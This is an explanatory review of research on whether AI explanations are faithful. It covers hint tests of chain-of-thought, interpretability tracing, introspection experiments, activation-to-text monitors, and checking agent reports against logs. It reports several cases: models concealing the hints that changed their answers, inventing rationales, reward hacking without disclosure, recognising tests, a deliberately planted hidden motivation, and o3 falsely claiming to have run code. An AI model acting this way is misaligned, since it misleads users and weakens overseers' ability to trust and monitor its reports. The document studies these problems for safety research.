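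Empty explanations can even improve decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to detect deceptive texts with help from an AI system. One group saw words highlighted by LIME and another saw words highlighted at random. Both kinds of highlighting reliably improved people's decisions. The AI alone was better at this task than the people, so the random highlights may have helped by making people follow the AI more often. Improved accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is informative unless the experiment also tests an empty one.

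### Readers infer more than an explanation contains

People can also draw false conclusions from true explanations. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes interviews in which people used explanations of a model's decisions about applicants. When an explanation didn't contain the information they wanted, they made assumptions about how the explanation worked and derived an answer from those. They rarely concluded that the information was missing.

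Participants shown feature attributions often ranked the inputs correctly, but four of them also treated the sign and size of an input's contribution as a guide to how the applicant should change that input. The refused loan applicant would make the same mistake if she took the −3 for her missed payment to mean that a clean record would get her the loan.

Another type of explanation plots how one applicant's prediction changes as a single input varies. All the participants used the slope or shape of these curves to try to work out which inputs mattered most. Some also assumed that the curves would look the same for other applicants, which would be true of the simple loan formula but often not of a more complex model.

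The study is small and can't show how common these mistakes are, but it does show a weakness in tests that cover only what an explanation contains. Someone could answer every question correctly and still change the wrong thing before applying again.

### What makes an explanation understandable

Researchers often recommend explanations that compare the outcome with an alternative, name only a few causes, suit the reader's knowledge and state their own limits. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* finds two of these features, comparison with an alternative and suiting the reader's knowledge, in theories of how people explain things to each other. Its new evidence comes from interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts. Interviews are a good way to learn what people want from an explanation, but they don't establish what helps people understand it.

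A refused applicant who asks "why?" may want to know why the bank didn't approve her, or why it approved her neighbour and not her. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why someone asked `why'*, asked people which alternative they thought a questioner had in mind. The best predictor of their choices was how expected each outcome seemed in hindsight, which suggests that people consider what the questioner would find surprising. This is good evidence about how people interpret questions, but the study doesn't test whether they learn more from an answer that explains why one outcome happened rather than another.

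Most of the evidence on the answers themselves comes from ratings. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) asked people whether they preferred full or contrastive explanations of software agents that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, and how much they trusted the system. In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, people who saw incorrect outputs rated counterfactual explanations about as helpful as causal ones.

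**Few causes.** The credit stories by Martens and colleagues offer some objective evidence that brevity helps. The stories covered only the most important inputs in at most eight sentences, and readers understood them better than charts. But they also used ordinary sentences and ended with a summary, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of having fewer causes. Some lay readers in the earlier survey complained that the stories left out too many inputs.

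**Fit with the reader's knowledge.** Knowing a subject can help people recognise a poor explanation without helping them understand a faulty system. In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, when the system was wrong, people rated its explanations less helpful if they knew the subject. But they predicted its outputs correctly only 42% of the time, compared with 52% in an unfamiliar subject and 50% for guessing. They probably expected the system to give the sensible answer.

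Explanations are more useful when they add something readers can combine with what they already know. In one experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), people made loan decisions using an AI's predictions of who would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, people were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have earned more profit. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. In a second experiment, explanations improved accuracy by complementing information participants already had, yet participants still undervalued them, so asking people which explanations they want would have missed this benefit.

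**Stated limits.** The objective evidence is strongest here, though more of it concerns measures of certainty and warnings than full accounts of what an explanation omits. Papenkordt and colleagues found that numerical measures of certainty helped people notice uncertain and incorrect advice, but people still followed the advice much less often than those numbers justified. An earlier study by Marusich and her colleagues found that people made better decisions when they saw a prediction's uncertainty than when they saw the prediction alone. Jessica Bo and her colleagues found in 2025 that permanent disclaimers tended to make people's reliance on language models more appropriate.

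Even the best of these features can't show a reader whether an explanation is faithful. Some of the Eurovision explanations included praise for the singer's delivery, although participants had been told that the AI received only the artist, country and lyrics. No participant pointed out the mismatch. One of the credit stories described the applicant as living in his own house, while the table of facts beside it listed him as renting. A careful reader could catch that mistake by checking the table, but the table wouldn't reveal whether the story gave the wrong input as the main reason for the refusal.

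## Tests on models: does the stated reason change with the real one?

A refused applicant can't tell from her letter whether it names the input that mattered, but anyone who can rerun the bank's system can find out without reading its formula. They could swap the postcodes of a thousand refused applicants for unlisted ones, see which decisions change, and count how many of those applicants' letters left out the postcode.

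Researchers test language models in much the same way. They change a factor that affects the answer, then check whether the model's explanation, usually its chain of thought, includes that factor.

### The hint test

The most common version plants a hint in a question. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used these steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint at a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor who is an expert in the subject believes the answer is B.
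3. Keep the case only if the model's answer changes to the hinted one.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The result is a ratio:

mention rate = (switched answers whose explanation mentions the hint) ÷ (all answers that switched to the hinted one)

Suppose a model answers 400 questions and switches to the hinted answer on 100 of them. Its chain of thought mentions the hint in 30 of those 100 cases, so the mention rate is 30%. The other 300 questions don't count because the hint didn't change the answer, so an explanation can leave it out without misleading anyone.

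Some of the 100 switches may be due to chance, because a model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Suppose the model also switched to each of the other wrong options about 10 times. Then about 10 of the 100 switches would probably have happened without the hint, and it would not be a fault to leave the hint out of those explanations. Young reduced this problem by using a setting that makes a model give almost the same output each time.

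### Earlier tests

Miles Turpin and his colleagues introduced this approach for chains of thought in 2023. They biased the prompt, for instance by giving worked examples in which the right answer always had the same letter. The models' answers shifted towards that letter, but their reasoning rarely mentioned the pattern. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that the written reasoning can't be all that determines the answer, because it stays roughly the same in the relevant respect when the biasing feature and the answer change.

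The same year, Tamera Lanham and her colleagues at Anthropic altered the chain of thought itself and checked whether the answer changed. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, paraphrased it or replaced it with filler. If the answer stays the same through all of these changes, the model didn't need the text. The results varied a lot between tasks and with model size. A model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) depended on its reasoning more than both smaller and larger ones. But a strong model may ignore a damaged chain because it can solve the problem without one. The title of a later replication, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, reflects the same concern.

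In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the hint test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks where a cheat earned a high score. The models learned to cheat, but on most of the tasks they almost never mentioned the cheat.

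Feature attributions had already failed comparable checks. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and his colleagues replaced the learned weights of image-recognition networks with random ones. An explanation that depends on what the network has learned should then change completely, but some popular methods highlighted nearly the same parts of the picture as before. In 2020, Dylan Slack and his colleagues hid racially biased classifiers from both LIME and SHAP by making the classifiers treat artificial cases differently from real ones.

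### Twelve models and five kinds of hint

Young tested twelve models with published weights, from nine families, where Chen and colleagues had tested only two models. He used 300 questions from MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. With six kinds of hint, this came to 41,832 runs. Young left one hint out of the main comparison because it only moved the target answer to the top of the list, which changed few answers and gave the models no words to repeat. The other five hints caused 10,276 switches.

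A separate language model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified 69.7% of the chains of thought as treating the hint as a reason for the answer. The table also gives the results of a more lenient scoring method.

| What the hint told the model | Switched answers | Mention rate, Sonnet judge | Mention rate, lenient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
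| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags attached to the question give this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The Sonnet judge's mention rates were lowest for social pressure and highest for rule-breaking, although Young had expected subtle hints, such as the data tags, to get the fewest mentions. He suggests that training encourages models to flag ethical problems. The wording may also explain the high rate for rule-breaking, because the hint about the stolen answer explicitly told the model to use the information, and a model that follows an instruction is likely to repeat it. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

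The models differed even more than the hints, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained very little of this. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, scored 56.3% and 81.0%. A single model's score could also vary widely between hints. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the grader hint in 96.4% of switched cases and the professor hint in only 24.2%, so its average of 68.3% is far from both.

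DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues had reported. Young's hints were more explicit, which probably made them easier to mention. The two studies also scored the explanations differently, and the model may have changed between them.

### What counts as mentioning a hint

The scoring method can change the result substantially. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scored the same 10,276 chains of thought in three ways. A search for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", gave an overall rate of 74.4%. The second method, listed as lenient in the table, added a panel of three language models to judge the chains that the search had missed, which raised the rate to 82.6%. The third method, the Sonnet judge, gave 69.7%. The 74.4% figure is uncertain because the paper's breakdown by hint implies about 82%.

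The two methods disagree most when the suggested answer comes from a professor. In 883 cases the lenient method found an acknowledgement and the Sonnet judge didn't, while the reverse happened only twice. In Young's example, a model writes that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis, it also arrives at B. The search counts this as a mention because the professor appears in the text, but the Sonnet judge interprets the text as presenting the model's own analysis as the reason.

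Young considers both readings defensible. The stricter one seems better for someone who wants to know why the model gave its answer. A letter might say, "We noted your postcode. After a careful review of your income, we have refused your application." It mentions the postcode, but the applicant would conclude that her income was the problem. In the hint test, the model had given a different answer before it saw the professor's opinion, so its claim to have reached B independently is doubtful at best.

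The Sonnet judge isn't always stricter, though. It generously counted the phrase "expected format" as a reference to the data tags. No people labelled these chains, so neither method has an independent check.

The choice of scoring method also changes which models rank highest. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve under the lenient method and seventh under the Sonnet judge, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. These figures contradict the claim in *Lie to Me* that the relative rankings are stable across both methods. A buyer who chooses a model for its published faithfulness score could choose a different one if the score came from the other method.

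### The thinking text and the answer

Reasoning models produce two texts, a long chain of thought (often called "thinking") and a final answer. Many users read only the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 cases where a model had given the wrong answer suggested by a hint, and searched both texts for words connected with the hint.

The words appeared only in the thinking text in 55.4% of cases, in both the thinking text and the answer in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. The thinking-only share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

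Two problems make this gap look larger than it is. The prompt had asked for exactly one option, and in the models with the largest gaps the answer was mostly a bare letter, such as "C". Such an answer contains no explanation, true or false, so it doesn't show concealment. The keywords also included ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which could easily turn up by chance in thousands of words of thinking.

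Some answers did give false reasons. One question was about diabetic patients with catheters, and a hint pointed to the wrong option, D. In its thinking text, DeepSeek-R1 noted that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported option B. Its final answer was D, which it rationalised by saying that diabetes makes urine more dilute and so leaves fewer minerals to form a crust on the catheter. Young found no mention of this mechanism in the thinking text. Step-3.5-Flash also chose D, but its answer referred to "the provided answer key".

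Young read more than 60 cases closely and found several like this one, which show that models sometimes invent reasons after following a hint. He doesn't report how common such cases are.

### A lower rate with a different denominator

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports a much lower figure. In December 2025, Mehta gave eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, multiple-choice questions with hints at wrong answers. The models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials with an ordinary prompt. The rate was 2.0% for GPT-5.2 and 57.1% for Qwen3-235B, though Qwen3-235B took part in very few trials.

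The 20.7% isn't comparable with Young's 69.7%, because Mehta divides by all the trials, including those in which the model ignored the hint. In one such trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked what GDP stands for, and a tag marked a wrong answer as verified. The model explained what gross domestic product is and chose the right option without mentioning the tag. The tag seems to have had no effect on the answer, so the explanation can be faithful without mentioning it, although Mehta treats the omission as an example of the problem.

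For a rough comparison, models in Mehta's main experiment chose the hinted answer in 1,281 of 5,788 trials and mentioned the hint in 899 of those 1,281, or 70%. The rate is probably lower in ordinary use, because in a third of the trials the prompt told the models to look for hints and report them. Every trial in the main experiment also contained a hint, so nobody knows which answers the models would have given without one.

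After each answer, Mehta asked the model whether it had noticed any hints. With the ordinary prompt, the models said yes 99.4% of the time, and Mehta concludes that they deliberately leave hints out. This is weak evidence of intention because the question itself mentions hints, so a model may simply be agreeing, as Mehta acknowledges. The counts are also inconsistent. The reported percentages allow for only about 33 denials, but Mehta lists 317 trials in which a model followed a hint and then denied noticing it.

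Telling models that researchers were monitoring their reasoning made almost no difference to how often they reported hints (21.8% of the time). Telling them to look for hints and report any they found raised the rate to 100%, or to between 85% and 90% in a later experiment with more kinds of hint. In another experiment, though, the same instruction reduced accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and made models follow the wrong hints more often (53.2% of the time instead of 29.5%).

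Given the same instruction, models appeared to report hints in 68.2% of 220 trials that contained none. Some of these may be scoring errors, because Mehta's keyword list includes the word "hint" and would count "I see no hints here" as a report of one.

### What an omitted hint leaves open

Suppose a model switches its answer to B because of the professor, then writes five steps of chemistry that lead to B without mentioning the professor. The omission doesn't prove that the model ignored the chemistry. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that any short text has to leave things out, and that researchers have mistaken incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones.

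Researchers ran the hint test on three small models. Like earlier researchers, they found that the chain of thought usually left out the hint, as it did in at least 80% of the cases where the model switched its answer. They then tested those same cases in other ways. In one test, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of the cases in many settings and in as many as 60% in one, so the text had mattered to the answer in those cases. In another, they altered the model to make it forget one reasoning step at a time. This test is lenient, because a chain passes if forgetting any single step changes the answer. For one of the models, at least half the chains they could test passed.

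They also found that a hint can act through the written reasoning without appearing in it. *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* describes how this might happen. Hidden information can push each of the many small choices in reasoning slightly in the same direction, while every step still looks plausible. For example, a loan officer who has heard a rumour about an applicant might read every doubtful entry in her file unfavourably. The officer's notes would record reasoning that did affect the decision, but they would leave out the rumour that influenced that reasoning.

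Zaman and Srivastava's third argument is weaker. They drew many chains of thought for each question and calculated the chance that at least one in a group would mention the hint. With the professor hint, this reached nearly 90% for one model in groups of 16. They take this as a sign that the explanations were incomplete rather than unfaithful. But if every chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be

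1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

A user normally gets one explanation, which would not mention the professor 87% of the time. For the other two models, the figure stayed below 50%. With hints in data tags or visual marks, extra attempts hardly helped.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that we can infer little about the other steps from a missing hint, but the omission still matters to the reader. The hint test keeps only the cases in which adding the hint changed the answer, so apart from accidental switches, the omitted hint caused the change. A reader who relied on the chemistry alone would wrongly expect the same answer without the professor's hint.

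### When a model needs its written reasoning

A model can follow a hint like "the answer is B" without any working. If it has to calculate something to use a hint, it is more likely to write the calculation down. METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI models can do, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025).

METR's researchers chose mathematics problems that the models could not solve and gave them clues to the answers. A right answer therefore shows that the model used the clue, unless it guessed. Guessing is easy with multiple-choice questions, which Anthropic had used in an earlier version of the test, so METR used problems whose answers were whole numbers. The 131 clues ranged from simple statements to puzzles. One was a programmer's note that gave the answer as the length of a line of Latin text plus 4,002.

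METR looked at 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. It found only three in which the model may have neither shown its main steps nor mentioned the clue. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that Scott Emmons and his colleagues similarly concluded in 2025 that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

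METR's result depends on what it calls "relaxed faithfulness", which requires an explanation to either include the main steps or acknowledge the clue. In one of its invented examples, a model writes that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2. The explanation passes because the steps that follow lead from the clue to the answer, even though the dream is false. Under a strict definition that requires mentioning the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues.

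The relaxed definition suits METR's purpose, which is to catch models that plan something harmful. To do that, a monitor needs to detect when a model didn't reach its answer by working through the problem. In METR's main test, another language model read the reasoning without seeing the clue. It detected 99.3% of the runs that used the clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. METR had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

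In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct chains of thought from Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, and planted a mistake in one step. They cut off everything after the mistake and had the model continue. The mistake led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on easy school mathematics and in 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks.

Different kinds of planted mistakes could have explained the difference, so Jia and Mu also tried similar mistakes on both levels. Verbal mistakes in easy mathematics led to wrong answers only 6.5% of the time, while changed numbers in hard arithmetic did so 64.5% of the time. The exact rate for hard tasks is less certain because two people who checked a sample judged that the model had ignored the mistake in 40% of one group of these cases. Even if the same were true of all the hard cases, the rate would be about 25%, still far above the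 rate for easy ones.

These findings suggest that the hint tests were run where chains of thought are least reliable. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), reports that written reasoning often adds very little on knowledge tests such as MMLU. MMLU supplied 300 of Young's 498 questions and all of Mehta's.

This is reassuring for long plans and difficult calculations, but much less so for a refused loan. A model can mark someone down for a postcode, a foreign name or a manager's opinion without writing out any reasoning. Such influences resemble the simple hints, which models often fail to mention.

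### Different tests, different verdicts

One of Lanham and colleagues' tests compares a model's answers with and without written reasoning. If the answers differ, the reasoning counts as faithful because it affected the answer. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, ran this test on four models with 100 school mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 had the highest score, 0.54, although it had mentioned hints in only 2.0% of trials in Mehta's other study. The two studies used different tasks, but their tests also measure different properties, since a model can depend on its written reasoning and still leave out the hint that prompted it.

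The test that compares answers with and without written reasoning also penalises models for being good at arithmetic. If a model can work out 8 − 3 − 4 without writing anything, it will answer 1 either way, and a correct written calculation will be scored as unfaithful. One of Mehta's results suggests the score is also unstable. When Mehta took five chains of thought per problem instead of one, the average for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0.27 to 0.89. More samples from the same model should make the average more precise, not triple it, so the jump probably came from the measurement.

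### What passing a test proves

Testers can only test factors they have thought of. Suppose the bank's letters mention the postcode whenever it was decisive. They pass the postcode test, but they might never mention that the system also marks down applicants with foreign names. Qwen3.5-27B's results with the grader and the professor show that success with one factor is little evidence of success with another.

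A model can also pass the hint test when its explanations have no connection to its reasons. The test counts only answers that switched, so a model that mentioned every hint it saw would score 100%, even though its explanations would be false whenever they named a hint that hadn't affected the answer. Zaman and Srivastava warn that training models to do well on these tests may produce more mentions of hints without making explanations more faithful. To detect this, a tester would also have to count how often the model wrongly gives hints that didn't change its answer as reasons.

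## Checking the account against the model's internals and the action log

Someone with a record of what a system did can check an explanation against it step by step, without guessing which inputs to change. For a language model, researchers can record the activity inside the network while it computes an answer. If the model works as an agent, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, the surrounding software can also log every action it takes.

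### How a model added 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, correctly answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. When asked how it got that, it says it used the method taught in schools, adding the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carrying the 1, and then adding the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the model's internal activity and found that it had used a different method.

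Single neurons are usually thought to mix unrelated concepts, so the researchers built a more readable replacement for part of the network. Its 30 million "features" together do roughly the same job as the original neurons, with only a few active at a time. To label a feature, the researchers look at the inputs that activate it. For arithmetic, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activity on a grid. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" appears as evenly spaced dots.

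They then calculated how strongly the active features influenced each other and the answer, removed the weak links, and grouped features with similar meanings. The result is an "attribution graph". For 36 + 59, it contains two paths that run in parallel:

- **Rough size.** Features for adding something near 57 lead to a feature for "about 36 plus about 60", which leads to one for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit.** A feature for a number ending in 9 leads to one for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which leads to one for a sum ending in 5.

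The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The graph has no step that carries a 1. The researchers also traced the answer in the conversation where the model described carrying and found the same features, so the model had not switched to the school method there.

The graph describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. To test such hypotheses, the researchers changed features in the real model and checked whether its output changed as predicted. For example, the model correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, but it answered Sacramento when they replaced its "Texas" features with "California" ones.

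The researchers tested the last-digit path on a list of academic references, where the model was predicting the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, whose last digits are again 9 and 6. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" features with "9 plus 9" ones, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model uses these features to get the last digit.

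This is strong evidence about one sum, but we can't infer from it how often models misdescribe their own work. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even in those, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

### What the sum means for the narration proposal

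The model's account of carrying digits is easy to follow and correct as arithmetic, but it fails the requirement that a machine's explanation be derived from what the machine did. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, while training adjusted its network to add in whatever way produced right answers. The explanation is unfaithful even though the same network did the addition. The bank's letter-writing program had the same defect, but there the cause seemed to be that a different program had made the decisions.

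The model's account is partly right. It did combine the 6 and the 9 using a memorised table of one-digit sums, as many people do. But it invented the carrying and the separate sum of the tens, which could mislead someone trying to predict its mistakes. A pupil who forgets to carry gets 85, while a model that estimates the size of the answer poorly could get 85 or 105.

A faithful explanation would have been just as short: "I estimated that the sum was about 92 and separately worked out that it ended in 5." The network's process was simple enough to describe in this case, but the model didn't describe it, and researchers had to find and name the steps before this explanation could be written.

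In another case, the explanation agreed with the internals. The model read about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, blood pressure of 162/98 and mildly raised liver enzymes. When asked which other symptom to check for, it chose visual disturbances and explained that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt didn't contain the word, but features for preeclampsia were active. When the researchers suppressed them, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a symptom of bile duct and gallbladder disorders. The stated reason was therefore a real cause of the answer, but the explanation was incomplete because it didn't mention that the pregnancy had contributed far more to the diagnosis than the other facts.

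Some graphs don't show whether the model's explanation matches its computation. For a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain and wrote that the answer would affect the diagnosis and its urgency. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under the competing diagnoses.

### Asking models about their own activity

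It would be much cheaper to ask a model what is happening inside it than to trace a graph for every answer. But models have read many descriptions of people's thoughts and can imitate them, so a convincing answer proves little. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, dealt with this by planting a known concept in the network and then asking about it. Anthropic first published these experiments in October 2025. They work as follows:

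1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "dust", and record its internal activity just before it replies.
2. Subtract the average activity for other words. The remainder represents "dust".
3. In a new conversation, explain that researchers may inject "thoughts", add the "dust" pattern to the model's activity, and ask whether it detects one.
4. Count a success only if the model reports an injected thought, identifies it correctly, does so before it has written the word, and stays coherent.

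Without the timing condition, a model that had started writing about dust could infer the rest from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials when the researchers injected the pattern at the best place and strength. Chance or a bias towards "yes" is unlikely to explain this, because the model never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, and injections didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. A pattern for dust might also have led the model to report an injection just to mention dust, so the researchers tried another prompt that let it talk about any concept if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

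Lindsey requires a report to be "grounded", which means that it would have changed if the internal state had been different. A derived narration has to meet the same condition, and these reports met it. But most trials failed. In one, the injected word was "ocean", and the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When the prompt didn't explain injections and asked only whether anything unusual was happening, 2 of 50 replies suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

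Even the successes verify only that the model noticed something and named it. Opus 4.1 also described one injection as "overly intense", but the experiment had no way to check that description. Detecting an injection may also be easier than identifying it. Some large open-weight models can detect an injection they can't identify, and they then tend to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Such a model would correctly report that something had affected its answer but misidentify what it was.

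Another experiment comes closer to asking a model why it did something. The researchers put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense and then asked about it. The model normally replied that the word was an accident. But if they had also injected the "bread" pattern into the model's activity before that point, it replied that the word was intentional. This answer drew on the model's earlier internal state, which is better than guessing from the text, but it was still false because the researchers had chosen the word.

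Noticing a planted concept is also much simpler than explaining a decision. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues tested something closer to the loan case in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between flats, loans, holidays and other options, using weights for features such as natural light and quiet surroundings. The weights were random, so the models couldn't work them out from common sense. The models could report their learned weights with some accuracy, and extra training made their reports more accurate, even for decisions they had not been trained to make. A refused applicant would find such weights useful. But a model can report how much each fact matters to its choices without being able to report how it combines them, just as Haiku could report that its answer depended on 36 and 59.

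In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues trained models to describe what their features represented, how parts of their internal activity affected the output, and which words of a prompt had influenced an answer. The correct answers came from existing interpretability methods, so the models' explanations can only be as reliable as those methods. A model generally explained itself better than a different model could, even a more capable one, which suggests that it was making some use of access to its own internals.

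### Translating internal activity into text

Another approach is to train a separate model to interpret a network's internal activity. *LatentQA* introduced a decoder that answers open-ended questions about this activity. Training such a decoder requires examples of activity paired with correct descriptions. Researchers have these only where they already know what the activity should contain, for instance because they wrote the instructions given to the network.

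Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for correct descriptions. They train two copies of the model together. A "verbaliser" turns a snapshot of internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, into a few paragraphs of text. A "reconstructor" sees only the text and tries to recover the numbers. Both improve as the recovered numbers get closer to the originals. The score is

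variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) ÷ (average squared distance from the mean)

A reconstructor that always predicted the average activity would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A high score shows that the text contains a lot of information about the activity, but not that a person will understand it correctly, because the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on ordinary summaries of the text the model had been reading, then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from normal language.

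False statements can also survive the training. If the model is reading about a royal dynasty, the verbaliser may name a king who doesn't appear in the text, and the wrong name could still help the reconstructor because it points to the right subject. Anyone can catch this mistake by checking the text. A false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch, so the researchers rely on themes that recur across several snapshots and look for independent evidence.

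One way to test a description of a model's internal activity is to edit the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a man who grabs a carrot. At the end of the first line, the verbaliser's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", used the reconstructor to turn both versions into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activity. The second line, which had ended in "starving rabbit", now ended in "ferocious mouse". This worked only about half the time, but the successes are hard to explain if the description was unrelated to what the model was about to write.

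Training data can also provide a check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a foreigner whose real language was Russian. One of the prompts mentioned vodka, which might have been the cause, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced the word with "champagne". They then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

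Descriptions of what a model believes are the hardest to verify. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude recognised a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. There is no known correct figure to check these against, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked that the signs became rarer when they made the tests more realistic, as they should if the tool is measuring recognition.

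Anthropic also had AI auditors investigate a model that researchers had deliberately trained to have a hidden motivation, so the right answer was known. The motivation showed itself in odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Auditors with the new tool found it 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors without it. The tool helped a lot, but auditors using it still failed in at least 85% of attempts. It also takes a lot of computation, because it writes hundreds of words or word fragments for each snapshot.

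Simpler tools leave less room for invention because they don't write sentences. One such tool, the "J-lens", lists concepts that a model is representing at an intermediate stage. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, 2026) describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. The improved version still needs a filter to remove spurious words, and a list of concepts doesn't show how one led to another.

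In December 2026, Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team reported that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to obtain, but that translating internal activity into text was turning out to be feasible. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such translation tools in production, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. It uses them partly because models' written reasoning is becoming a weaker alternative. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

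### Comparing an agent's report with its log

Checking an agent's report is much easier because the software that runs the agent can log every command, file and result. When an agent finishes a task, it usually writes a summary of what it did. If the summary includes "I ran the tests and they all passed", anyone can look in the log for the test command and its output.

A report can fail this check by saying something false or by leaving out something important. Suppose a manager asks an agent to add up a year's sales from twelve monthly files, but the June file is missing. If the agent reports "I added up all twelve files," the log will show that this is false, because the agent opened only eleven. If it reports "I added up the monthly files, and the total is 1.1 million," the statement may be true, but it leaves out the missing file, and the manager will assume the total covers the whole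 year.

False statements are easier to find than omissions, because a checker can look in the log for an entry that matches each sentence of the summary. To find omissions, the checker has to go through the log and decide which entries the reader needed to know about. Most entries don't matter, and a summary that listed every one of the hundreds of files an agent may open would be useless. Researchers avoid this judgment by planting an obstacle, so that they know in advance what an honest summary has to mention.

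*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues at Transluce, 2025) gives an early example of a model making false statements about its own actions. The model, an OpenAI reasoning model, often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. It once claimed to have done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the numbers into its answer. When users questioned such claims, it often defended them by making up more details. The paper suggests several causes. One is that the model no longer had access to its reasoning from earlier turns, so when a user asked how it had got a number, it had no record of this and made up an answer.

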